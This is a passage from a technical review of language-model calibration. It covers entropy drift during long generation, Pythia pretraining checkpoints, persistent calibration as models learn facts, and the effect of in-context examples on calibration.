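Tests on human text don't measure this drift because the text never includes the model's own mistakes. High uncertainty after a garbled passage may be correct if garbled passages in the training data are usually followed by more garbled text.

Mistakes also lead to more mistakes in tasks with right answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long series of simple steps and found that they stayed accurate for longer when they saw only the most recent steps, which hid most of their earlier errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises that work as showing that errors in the history caused further errors in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, regardless of size, but not when the models reasoned in writing first. These experiments measured accuracy rather than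 entropy, and models with a reasoning mode have had post-training, so the results support the general mechanism more than any claim about base models.

### The rare-token argument

Cao uses a simple model to predict how fast drift should shrink with more training data. In this model, a learner sees m training tokens, counts how often each one occurs, and generates text by sampling from those counts. If it emits a token that it saw only once in training, its entropy stays higher by a fixed amount for the rest of the text.

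The chance of derailing at each step is the share of training tokens that occurred exactly once. If the training text is "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", five of its ten tokens ("sat", "on", "mat", "and" and "slept") occur once, so the chance is 0.5. More data lowers this chance because words like "sat" will appear again, but it also adds new words that have appeared only once.

Which effect wins depends on how quickly word frequencies fall. Suppose the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 1, the 100th token is 100 times rarer than the first, and with α = 1.5 it is 1,000 times rarer. The tokens that a learner typically sees once in m draws have a probability near 1/m, which puts them at ranks around m^(1/α). The number of such tokens therefore grows as m^(1/α), and dividing by m gives their share of the training text:

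$$\text{chance of derailing per token} \;\propto\; m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

| α | Exponent, 1/α − 1 | Effect of ten times more data | Data needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | None | No amount is enough |
| 1.1 | −0.09 | 19% lower | 100 billion times more |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | 54% lower | 1,000 times more |

As long as derailing is rare, the entropy gap is proportional to the chance of derailing, so it scales with the same exponent. If a model has a 0.05% chance of derailing per token and derailing adds 4 nats of entropy, the gap is about 0.2 nats at token 100 and 1.6 nats at token 1,000.

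Cao estimated α at 0.918 for WikiText (Wikipedia articles), 1.114 for WritingPrompts (stories from Reddit) and 1.5 for CodeContests (solutions to programming problems). The argument therefore predicts almost no improvement for prose and moderate improvement for code. The exponent for WikiText is best read as about zero. The formula gives +0.09, which would mean that more data makes drift worse, but the derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary, whose probabilities can only add up to 1 if α is above 1.

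The argument is only a rough guide to real language models, because they have a fixed vocabulary and see almost every token many times in training. Cao responds that ideas and phenomena in text may be as unevenly distributed as words, so some will always appear only once in a model's training data. That is plausible, but α for ideas need not equal α for words. Cao also estimated α from the 5,000 most common words in each collection, while the argument depends on the rarest ones.

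### Measurements on 19 base models

To measure the gap in real models, Cao gave each model the first 128 tokens of 5,000 human-written texts from each collection, along with the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and had it generate up to 1,024 tokens for each text. Cao then compared the average entropy per token with the log loss on the human originals. The models were Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion).

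Entropy was well above log loss, and the gap widened as the texts went on. Within each family, the gap roughly followed a power law in parameter count, with these approximate exponents:

| Collection | Predicted | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.09 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | −0.10 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| CodeContests | −0.33 | −0.2 | −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means the gap is proportional to (scale)^(−0.10). To cut the gap to a tenth, scale must grow by a factor s where s^(−0.10) = 1/10, so s = 10¹⁰, or ten billion. A model with 7 billion parameters would have to grow to 7 × 10¹⁹ parameters. With an exponent of −0.35, a factor of about 720 is enough.

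Across existing model sizes, the newer families do better than this calculation suggests. Parameter count rises 144-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest. Over that range, an exponent of −0.13 would cut the gap on prose by about half, and an exponent of −0.35 would cut the gap on code by more than 80%. In Pythia, size made almost no difference to drift in prose, although larger models do predict human text better. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the family's avoidable loss on human text shrinks with an exponent of about −0.19.

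The ordering of the three collections fits the rare-token argument, but three is a small sample, and code differs from prose in many ways besides word frequency. The argument also strictly predicts an exponent of zero for the Pythia models on both code and prose, because they all trained on the same amount of text. Larger Pythia models still improve on code, so the improvement must have another cause. Perhaps larger networks learn more from each rare example.

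Differences in training data make the exponents still harder to interpret. Cao speculates that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 improve faster with size because their developers added a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text. Of the four families, only Pythia has public training details, so nobody outside the companies can check this. A data mixture shared by every size would also explain the faster improvement only if it helped large models proportionally more than small ones. Separating the effects of data and size would require training models of several sizes on each of several mixtures. The DataDecide models were trained this way, but the largest has only 1.3 billion parameters.

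### Truncated sampling and instruction tuning

People rarely see this drift because they seldom sample from a base model's full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. All three reduce the chance of sampling the odd token that starts the drift.

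But truncation also makes one-step predictions overconfident. Suppose a model correctly gives two tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. At a temperature of 0.8, these become 0.74 and 0.26, although the first token is still right only 70% of the time. The entropy falls by 0.041 nats and the log loss rises by 0.005. Cao found this trade-off in every model family tested, with temperatures from 0.95 to 0.8. The temperature that closed the gap was similar for small and large models, as expected if they drift to a similar degree.

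Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. In some of the largest models, entropy fell below log loss, so the gap changed sign. In Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error instead, but Cao suspects a problem with the tokenizer settings. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that post-training sharply concentrates probability early in a text and makes the output more stable. A chatbot's long, coherent answers are therefore not evidence that its base model doesn't drift.

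In principle, a model could avoid drift without giving up any log loss. Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power, then rescaling, calibrates the entropy without raising the loss. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, which is far too large to compute. Cao proves that a step-by-step approximation also works:

$$p'(v) \propto p(v)^{1+\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha\, h(v)},$$

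where h(v) is the total entropy expected in the rest of the text if the next token is v. (This α is an adjustable setting, unrelated to word frequencies.) A positive α penalises tokens that are likely to lead to confusion later.

The proof assumes that another model can predict h(v) accurately. This resembles Nakkiran and colleagues' condition for short answers, where a model must predict what its answer will mean before writing it. Predicting how uncertain the next thousand tokens will be is probably much harder, which may be why pretraining doesn't make this correction. Cao's procedure would need a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, which is about 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000.

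## How does calibration change during pretraining?

On ordinary text, a base model becomes well calibrated early in pretraining and stays that way as its accuracy rises. On multiple-choice questions, its calibration keeps improving for most of pretraining. The checkpoint evidence comes mainly from one model, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, which Zhu and colleagues tested at ten points in its training.

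From one checkpoint to the next, the number of parameters, the architecture and the order of the data stay the same, while the training tokens and the compute grow together. Of the 154 checkpoints for each size of Pythia, a family that *Pythia* (2023) introduced for studies of training and scale, one comes from before training, ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 come from every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step is one update of the weights. According to EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, every step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so the step number gives both the tokens and the compute:

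| Step | Training tokens | Share of the run | Compute for the 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 0.2% | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.4% | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 16,000 | 34 billion | 11% | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 128,000 | 268 billion | 90% | 2.3 × 10²¹ |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

Compute grows about 560-fold between the first and last rows, compared with a roughly 170-fold difference between the smallest and largest finished Pythia models in Zhu and colleagues' size comparison.

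Zhu and colleagues mistakenly call 1,000 steps one epoch. An epoch is a full pass through the training data, and 1,000 steps cover only 0.7% of Pythia's run. The whole run is just under one epoch of the Pile. When they write that models trained for less than one epoch do very badly, they mean the checkpoints from steps 256 and 512.

### One model from step 256 to step 143,000

Zhu and colleagues tested checkpoints from steps 256, 512 and 2,000, then from each doubling up to step 128,000, and finally from step 143,000. They used the same three tests as in their comparison of model sizes: next-token prediction, the first token of names in Wikipedia text, and MMLU questions with five examples in the prompt.

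On next-token prediction, accuracy and calibration both improved quickly at the start of pretraining. Expected calibration error (ECE) then settled at a low level, while accuracy kept rising. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model can be well calibrated even if it has had too little training to predict well.

A model needs to learn very little to become well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if it ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in text.

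An untrained network is also close to calibrated, because it spreads its probability almost evenly over about 50,000 tokens. The early calibration error that Zhu and colleagues saw therefore probably arose within the first few hundred steps, when the model began to favour some tokens before it had learned how often they were correct. Researchers could test this with Pythia's checkpoints from steps 0 to 128.

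Names took longer to learn. At steps 256 and 512, the model got almost none of them right, however confident it was. Longer training, like larger model size, made more difference to names than to tokens in general.

On MMLU, accuracy barely rose during training, but ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it went up. Some arithmetic helps to interpret this. If the probabilities of the four letters add up to 1, the top letter always has at least 0.25. A model that is right 25% of the time at every confidence level is then never underconfident, and

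$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - 0.25.$$

Pythia-1.4B's accuracy was only slightly above chance, so its ECE curve mostly measures how much unwarranted probability it put on one answer letter. That excess shrank over most of the training run, much as it did when model size increased.

### The rise at the last checkpoint

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rise in ECE at step 143,000 may be a sign of overfitting. They leave this as a hypothesis because Pythia has no later checkpoints.

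Overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The run makes less than one pass through the Pile, so even with some duplicate text, the model sees far less repetition than the image classifiers that became overconfident after many passes through their training data. A model that had overfitted the Pile should become overconfident on held-out text from it, but Zhu and colleagues found that next-token ECE stayed low. Overfitting should also have harmed larger models more, because they can memorise more, but at this same final step each larger Pythia model had a lower ECE on MMLU.

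The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, doesn't explain the rise well either. Developers usually lower it during a run, often along a cosine curve that ends at a tenth of the peak rate. On that schedule, it has already fallen to about 12% of the peak by step 128,000 and changes little afterward, so a sudden reversal would need some other cause.

Chance variation between checkpoints seems more likely. The weights keep changing during training, and a small shift in the model's preference for one answer letter changes its confidence on every question at once, so adding questions does not average the effect out. Sampling error is a smaller problem, because with about 14,000 questions the standard error of a 25% accuracy is only about 0.4 percentage points.

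Zhu and colleagues did not use the fourteen Pythia checkpoints between steps 128,000 and 143,000. A steady rise in ECE across these checkpoints would suggest a real change late in training, while irregular ups and downs would suggest noise.

Retraining a model with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, would show how much calibration curves vary between runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) makes this possible for five Pythia sizes by adding 45 runs, for a total of ten seeds per size. It reports that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded runs whose loss was well above the median for their size, which left only six runs at 14 million parameters and removed the standard release of the 160-million-parameter model. They compared loss rather than ECE, and only in models of up to 410 million parameters, but their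 exclusions are a reason for caution about any curve from a single run.

### Synthetic grammars

A model trained on artificial data shows the same early trend. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from formal grammars. Each grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with two or three others, and then replaces each of those, through five levels in all. Each level uses one of two sets of rules, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars.

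Higuchi and colleagues trained a 12-layer network to predict the next symbol. They also trained versions in which half the strings began with a label for the rules that had produced them. They measured ECE on unlabeled test strings at many points in training. ECE fell during training, with no significant difference between the versions, and by the end confidence closely matched accuracy.

The researchers control the source of these strings, so the training and test data come from exactly the same distribution, and there is no doubt about whether a test question resembles anything in the pretraining text. But the result covers only one model size, and strings of a few symbols are far simpler than language.

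The experiment also shows that two models can look equally well calibrated on next-token prediction throughout training, as measured by ECE, and still differ greatly in what they write. When the prompt contained five symbols, the model trained without labels completed 81% of the strings grammatically, while the model trained with labels for all five levels completed none. At 50 symbols, the two were almost equal, at 83% and 82%. The average loss at the sixth symbol, the first after the short prompt, was also nearly the same for both models, at 0.8867 and 0.8866.

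### Separating training data from the learning rate

An intermediate checkpoint has seen fewer tokens than a finished model, and it is also usually saved while the learning rate is still high, before the full decay. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models whose full training run was 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints were consistently less accurate on both general tasks and mathematics.

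Lowering the learning rate also affects how sensitive the model is to small changes in its weights. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes how this sensitivity, called sharpness, stays roughly constant while the learning rate is constant and rises when the rate falls. To test whether the decay causes this rise, the paper compares two runs that continue training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 steps. One run keeps the rate flat and the other reduces it to zero over the second half. Measuring ECE on two such runs would isolate the effect of the decay on calibration, because both see the same amount of the same kind of data.

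Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoided the problem in the byte-level models they trained themselves. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Each time the run reached a chosen amount of data, they copied the model and decayed the copy's learning rate to produce a finished model, while the original continued at the constant rate. This gave them models of six sizes, each at four amounts of data, all with complete schedules and without a separate run for each amount.

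The table shows how much, on average, the neural-network correction reduced individual models' loss on held-out text, in thousandths of a bit per byte. Each column has twice as much data per parameter as the one before.

| Parameters | Least data | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8M | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 2.7M | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 6.3M | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
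| 21M | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 50M | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 170M | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Training on eight times as much data made little difference to the smallest model and had no consistent effect on the others. In every column, the reduction in loss for the largest model was less than a twentieth of that for the smallest. Even the largest reduction, 8.7, was less than half a percent of that model's loss.

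Within a column, though, larger models were trained on more data, because the ratio of data to parameters is fixed. Comparing models diagonally keeps the amount of data the same. The 6.3-million-parameter model with the most data and the 50-million-parameter model with the least were both trained on 1.26 billion bytes, and their savings were 0.83 and 0.18. At 4.25 billion bytes, the savings were 0.58 for the 21-million-parameter model and 0.38 for the 170-million-parameter model. So size reduced the correctable error even when the amount of data was the same.

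In both of these pairs, the larger model used eight times the compute. But the 50-million-parameter model trained on the least data used about 30% less compute than the 21-million-parameter model trained on the most, and its saving was still only about a third as large, so more compute cannot explain that difference. Among the largest models, the savings are too small and irregular for reliable comparisons of this kind.

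Like the savings for public models, these figures are only lower bounds on miscalibration. They also begin too late to show the first phase of training. The four larger sizes were trained on at least 25 bytes of text per parameter. For Pythia-1.4B, that is about step 3,600, assuming the 4.7 bytes per token that Pythia averages on Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' texts, and its early improvement was probably over by then. In both studies, more training text after that point barely changes calibration on next-token prediction.

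### What each design can separate

Any two of parameter count, training tokens and compute determine the third, so researchers can ask only whether compute improves calibration more when they use it to train a larger model or to train on more data.

| Design | Stays the same | Changes together |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Pythia models of different sizes | Tokens | Parameters and compute |
| Checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B | Parameters | Tokens, compute and learning rate |
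| Byte-level models of several sizes, with a full schedule for each amount of data | Parameters or tokens exactly, compute approximately | The other two |

Pythia's checkpoints could be used to compare the calibration of different model sizes at equal training compute. The finished 1.4-billion-parameter model used about as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter model had used by step 17,000. But under a cosine schedule, the larger model would still be near its peak learning rate at that step, which could put it at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues followed only one model size through training, so they did not make this comparison.

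The byte-level experiment separates the effects of size and data better than the other two, but it covers only ordinary text and models of up to 170 million parameters. Zhu and colleagues saw the longest improvement on MMLU, but that result does not separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of the learning rate.

### Longer training of image models

For image models, longer pretraining slightly worsened calibration, while pretraining on more images raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compares BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for a smaller model, and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a larger one.

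Those models also differed in how long they trained, so the researchers varied the number of images and the number of training steps separately. Adding images without changing the number of steps made no significant difference to calibration, while adding steps without adding images made the models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

This conflicts with the language results less than it seems to. Training for more steps on a fixed set of images means repeating the same images more often, while Pythia's training hardly repeats its text. The image models also went through a second stage of training on ImageNet before the test, so their calibration reflects both stages.

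### Newer models and late training on curated data

Pythia's 300 billion training tokens are few by current standards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses checkpoints from two open models, OLMo-3-7B up to 6.1 trillion tokens and Apertus-8B up to 15 trillion. Pythia's whole run corresponds to the first 5% of that OLMo range and the first 2% of the Apertus range. Finished Qwen models, which also trained for much longer than Pythia, have low next-token ECE, which suggests that calibration on ordinary text survives long training. These results don't show whether ECE on exam questions keeps falling, levels off or rises after 300 billion tokens.

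Many recent base models, including OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), also go through a late stage called mid-training, in which developers lower the learning rate and switch to more carefully chosen data. Mid-training can change a model's abilities abruptly. On *How2Everything* (2026), a test of writing step-by-step instructions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 improved from 4.7 to 10.4 over the last nine-tenths of its main pretraining and then to 22.3 after mid-training. The 1-billion-parameter version went from 1.6 to 6.4.

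Gains this large could move calibration in either direction. If a model answers more questions correctly after training on the new data but its confidence stays the same, its overconfidence will shrink. Confidence could instead rise faster than accuracy if the data contains many clean questions with confident answers. A calibration curve that ends with the main pretraining stage would not show either change.

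OLMo 3 is well suited to testing whether late training changes calibration. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints from all three stages of the model's base training, including several from the last few thousand steps of each, so ECE could be compared before and after each stage boundary. Separating the effect of the curated data from that of the lower learning rate would take an extra run that lowers the rate on the original data.

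Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, measured calibration on factual questions using pretraining checkpoints of two newer open models, Olmo 3 and Marin 8B. They wanted to know whether a model's confidence in a particular answer changes when the model learns or forgets the fact, so they combined results from several later checkpoints instead of plotting calibration over the course of training.

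## Does confidence follow what a model learns?

Confidence only partly follows what a model learns. Wang and colleagues measured this in three open base models, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. When exactly one of two checkpoints of the same model answered a general trivia question correctly, the correct answer had the higher confidence in about two thirds of cases. On biomedical questions, the share was 56% to 60%.

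Low calibration error at every checkpoint doesn't show whether confidence follows what a model learns, because most questions stay easy or stay hard for the model. Olmo 3 7B got 59.5% of 4,960 TriviaQA questions right after 40% of its pretraining and 65.6% at the end. Between those two checkpoints, 527 questions went from wrong to right and 226 from right to wrong, while the other 4,207 (85%) stayed right or stayed wrong.

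A fixed list of confidences for these questions could assign 1 to those the model got right both times, 0 to those it got wrong both times, and 0.5 to the 753 it got right only once. Accuracy on those 753 was 30% at the first checkpoint and 70% at the second, so 0.5 is off by 20 points each time. The list's ECE is 0.20 × 753/4,960, or 0.03, at both checkpoints, so it stays well calibrated even though none of its confidences change.

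Wang and colleagues call the stricter requirement persistent calibration, meaning that a method's confidence estimates stay calibrated without further correction as the model's knowledge changes.

### Contrast sets

A contrast set contains only the questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong, such as the 753 above. If confidence depends only on the question, it is the same for both checkpoints, so its AUC on a contrast set is 0.5 (chance level).

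Choosing questions by their outcome makes calibrated confidences look wrong. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of being right on every question, and both give a confidence of 0.80. In the contrast set, exactly one answer in each pair is right, so accuracy is 50% and both checkpoints seem overconfident by 30 points. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the two confidences, p₁ and p₂, with

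$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{Z} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1).$$

For confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that only the first answer is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives 0.73 and 0.27. Two equal confidences, such as 0.8 and 0.8, both become 0.5.

The formula treats the two results as independent, but a later checkpoint develops from an earlier one and keeps most of its answers. Wang and colleagues argue that this dependence matters little once the answers differ, but it could still matter in the example. If both checkpoints were right 55% of the time, instead of the 48% that independence implies, the first alone would be right 25% of the time and the second alone 5%, so the first corrected confidence should be 0.83.

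As a check, Wang and colleagues fitted a correction to the data instead, and the main comparisons came out the same way. They also used a measure that doesn't need the correction and depends only on which of the two answers has the higher confidence.

### Untrained confidence and trained adapters

The evaluation used the later checkpoints of each model:

| Model | Checkpoints | Training tokens (trillions) | TriviaQA accuracy, first to last |
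|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 4 | 2.4 to 5.9 | 59.5% to 65.6% |
| Marin 8B | 3 | 11.1 to 12.7 | 68.4% to 76.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 4 | 2.2 to 5.5 | 69.7% to 77.7% |

The questions came from TriviaQA, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and BioASQ, a biomedical collection. Every prompt contained five examples. GPT 5.4 marked the answers, and one researcher checked 100 of its TriviaQA marks by hand. The only disagreements were on questions whose reference answers left out acceptable alternatives.

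The untrained confidence is a version of semantic confidence that uses beam search instead of random samples. Beam search builds several answers at once, token by token, and here keeps the ten most probable. The confidence is the total probability of the answers that share the most probable meaning.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on about 5,000 questions from TriviaQA or *Jeopardy!*, with answers marked right or wrong. With an adapter, the model rates a proposed answer from 0 to 9, and the confidence is the average rating, weighted by the probability of each digit. They trained some adapters on three earlier checkpoints and tested them on later ones. They trained others on the same checkpoints used in the evaluation, but with different questions, to show how much better an estimator could do.

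### Results by model

In each cell, the first figure is for the untrained confidence and the second is for the adapter trained on the same checkpoints. The last column weights gained and lost answers equally.

| Questions and model | AUC, all questions | AUC, contrast sets | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 7B | 0.884, 0.890 | 0.733, 0.795 | 65%, 69% |
| TriviaQA, Marin 8B | 0.897, 0.901 | 0.823, 0.840 | 63%, 67% |
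| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 32B | 0.903, 0.898 | 0.808, 0.827 | 68%, 69% |
| *Jeopardy!*, Olmo 3 7B | 0.873, 0.888 | 0.741, 0.855 | 67%, 75% |
| *Jeopardy!*, Marin 8B | 0.886, 0.890 | 0.760, 0.825 | 67%, 73% |
| *Jeopardy!*, Olmo 3 32B | 0.893, 0.894 | 0.754, 0.840 | 66%, 74% |

Marin's untrained confidence discriminates almost as well as the adapter on the full set of *Jeopardy!* questions (0.886 against 0.890), but much less well on the contrast sets (0.760 against 0.825). Good discrimination on the full set is therefore weak evidence of how well confidence responds to new knowledge.

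The contrast-set AUCs are also inflated, because the later checkpoint is usually the one that is right. A rule that ignores the questions and always gives the later checkpoint more confidence has an AUC of 0.735 for Marin on *Jeopardy!*, only slightly below the measured 0.760. The last column shows the results without this advantage.

It also removes most of the apparent benefit of size. From Olmo 3 7B to 32B, the untrained contrast-set AUC on TriviaQA rises from 0.733 to 0.808, but so does the AUC of the later-is-right rule, from 0.627 to 0.712. The share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence goes from 65% to 68% on TriviaQA and from 67% to 66% on *Jeopardy!*. With only two sizes to compare, these changes don't indicate a trend.

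A calibrated model can score below 100% in that column. Suppose a checkpoint gives "Sydney" a confidence of 0.60 and is wrong, and a later one gives "Canberra" 0.55 and is right. This pair lowers the model's score, but both confidences could be perfectly calibrated, since answers given 0.60 should be wrong 40% of the time. The adapter's higher scores are better evidence of a shortfall, because they show that an answer's probability does not fully reflect the model's information about whether the answer is right.

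### Calibration error on the full question sets

Averaged over the evaluation checkpoints, the smoothed ECE of the untrained confidence on TriviaQA was 0.069 for Olmo 3 7B, between 0.05 and 0.06 for Marin, and between 0.04 and 0.05 for Olmo 3 32B. On *Jeopardy!* it was between 0.02 and 0.03 for all three models. It was higher on BioASQ than on *Jeopardy!*, at 0.087 for Olmo 3 7B, 0.078 for Marin and 0.048 for Olmo 3 32B.

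ECE can fall even when confidences don't reflect what the model has since learned. Wang and colleagues took an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and applied it to later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, this lowered ECE from 0.069 to 0.033, probably because the model was overconfident. The old confidences were probably lower, and accuracy had risen since. On *Jeopardy!*, however, the same model's current confidences were better calibrated than its old ones.

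Correcting the confidences doesn't help either. Wang and colleagues used earlier checkpoints to fit a mapping from each untrained confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. The mapping brought ECE below 0.03 for every model on both trivia sets, but it changed no contrast-set AUC by more than 0.005.

A further test compared the later checkpoints' confidence in their own answers with the probability an earlier checkpoint gave to the same answers. The later checkpoints' confidence had a higher contrast-set AUC in five of six cases, which is the best evidence that untrained confidence responds to learning. The exception was Marin on *Jeopardy!*, where the earlier checkpoint scored 0.806 and the later ones 0.760. Wang and colleagues suggest that an earlier checkpoint can act as a tie-breaker, because checkpoints tend to make different mistakes and a checkpoint often gives a fairly high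 probability to the right answer even when it would have answered wrongly.

### Findings about trained adapters only

Adapters trained on earlier checkpoints raised AUC from 0.741 to 0.821 for Olmo 3 7B on *Jeopardy!* contrast sets, but lowered it from 0.808 to 0.688 for Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA.

The adapters also worked much better on later checkpoints than on earlier ones. An adapter trained on Olmo 3 7B at 10% of pretraining had an AUC of 0.870 on all TriviaQA questions when applied to the finished model, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the finished model itself. The finished model's adapter had an AUC of only 0.671 when applied to the 10% checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that internal features present early in training tend to persist, while an adapter trained late can rely on features that did not exist earlier.

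Training one adapter on several checkpoints made it more reliable. For Marin on *Jeopardy!*, this raised the contrast-set AUC of adapters trained on earlier checkpoints from 0.562 to 0.759. In another experiment, an adapter learned from correct labels at one checkpoint and random labels at the next. It generally failed at the second checkpoint but worked as well as before at the first. Many estimators can therefore fit one checkpoint equally well, but only some of them also work at another.

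These results are not evidence about the calibration that pretraining produces. The adapters learned from thousands of marked answers, while the untrained confidence comes from the same probabilities that pretraining adjusts. When training on text raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.20 to 0.70, the model's answer and its confidence change together. An adapter's confidence is not tied to what the model learns in this way. The adapters' advantage is also narrow, since on BioASQ contrast sets, adapters trained on trivia answers from the same checkpoints beat the untrained confidence in only three of six comparisons.

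### How much can question difficulty explain?

If some questions are hard for nearly every model, an estimator could be calibrated by recognising those questions, without access to what a particular model has learned. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* that small, weak models can predict with high accuracy whether a frontier model will answer a question correctly.

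*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model has any advantage in predicting its own success. The study took post-trained versions of Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and trained them to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether a given model would get it right. Qwen, the stronger model, was better at predicting both models' success, with an AUC of 0.753 against Llama's 0.747 for Llama's answers, and 0.763 against 0.732 for its own. Predicting its own success gave neither model a consistent advantage.

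The ECE was below 0.03 in all four cases, but a forecaster that always gives the same probability could do as well. The AUCs of about 0.75 are more informative, because they show that success can be partly predicted from the question alone.

The old confidences that Wang and colleagues reused give a rough idea of how much stays fixed during training. Across all questions, they had AUCs of 0.815 to 0.846, compared with 0.873 to 0.903 for current confidences, so they kept 83% to 86% of the discrimination above the chance level of 0.5. Question difficulty doesn't explain all of this, because an old confidence also reflects which facts that particular model had learned, most of which it retained.

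A model's knowledge of itself can also be hard to detect when other models find the same questions difficult. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded as either that model or another one read the question. Pairs of these models, all post-trained, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Across all questions, a classifier using another model's activations usually did about as well as one using the model's own.

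When Ashuach and colleagues kept only the questions on which two models differed, classifiers gained an advantage from using the model's own activations on factual questions. The gain in AUC was 0.015 to 0.034 for four models on TriviaQA. The advantage was not consistent in mathematics. So a model does hold some private information about which facts it knows, but these classifiers could extract only a small amount.

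A contrast set rules out question difficulty as an explanation for an estimator's success, but an estimator can still succeed if it has learned the answers itself. Wang and colleagues tested a predictor from Xiao and colleagues that is built on Qwen3-8B and reads both the question and the proposed answer. On TriviaQA contrast sets, its AUC was 0.808 for Olmo 3 7B, higher than even that of the adapter trained on the same checkpoints. Its AUC fell to 0.704 for Marin and 0.727 for Olmo 3 32B, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Qwen3-8B having learned fewer of the answers.

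Part of that fall occurs because the predictor's input doesn't identify which checkpoint an answer came from, so it can't use the fact that later checkpoints are right more often. When gained and lost answers were weighted equally, in five of six comparisons the predictor gave the right answer the higher confidence more often than the models' own untrained confidence did, though for Marin the difference was only about one percentage point.

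## Do in-context examples improve calibration?

Examples in the prompt don't reliably improve a base model's calibration. They help when the model answers lettered multiple-choice questions or judges its own answers. In text classification, a single example often makes calibration worse, and adding more usually reduces the error again. Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2020 and 2023.

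### Format, label bias and confidence

An in-context example can show the model what an answer looks like, push it towards one label regardless of the question, or change its confidence in a particular answer. All three effects change the model's probabilities, so each can change ECE.

Format matters most when the prompt doesn't list the allowed answers. In SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, the prompt gives a sentence and then "Sentiment:". The allowed answers are "Positive" and "Negative", but a base model with no examples could reasonably continue with "Mixed" or "Great".

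*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the first example can change a model's confidence much more than later ones. On AGNews, where the model sorts news stories into four topics, LLaMA-30B gave its answer an average probability of 0.214 when the prompt had no examples. This probability must be measured over the whole vocabulary, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 0.25. The entropy of the prediction was 3.92, which, if measured in nats, is equivalent to choosing among about 50 equally likely tokens. One example raised the probability to 0.821 and cut the entropy to 0.65, or about two equally likely tokens. The probability was 0.819 with four examples and 0.865 with eight.

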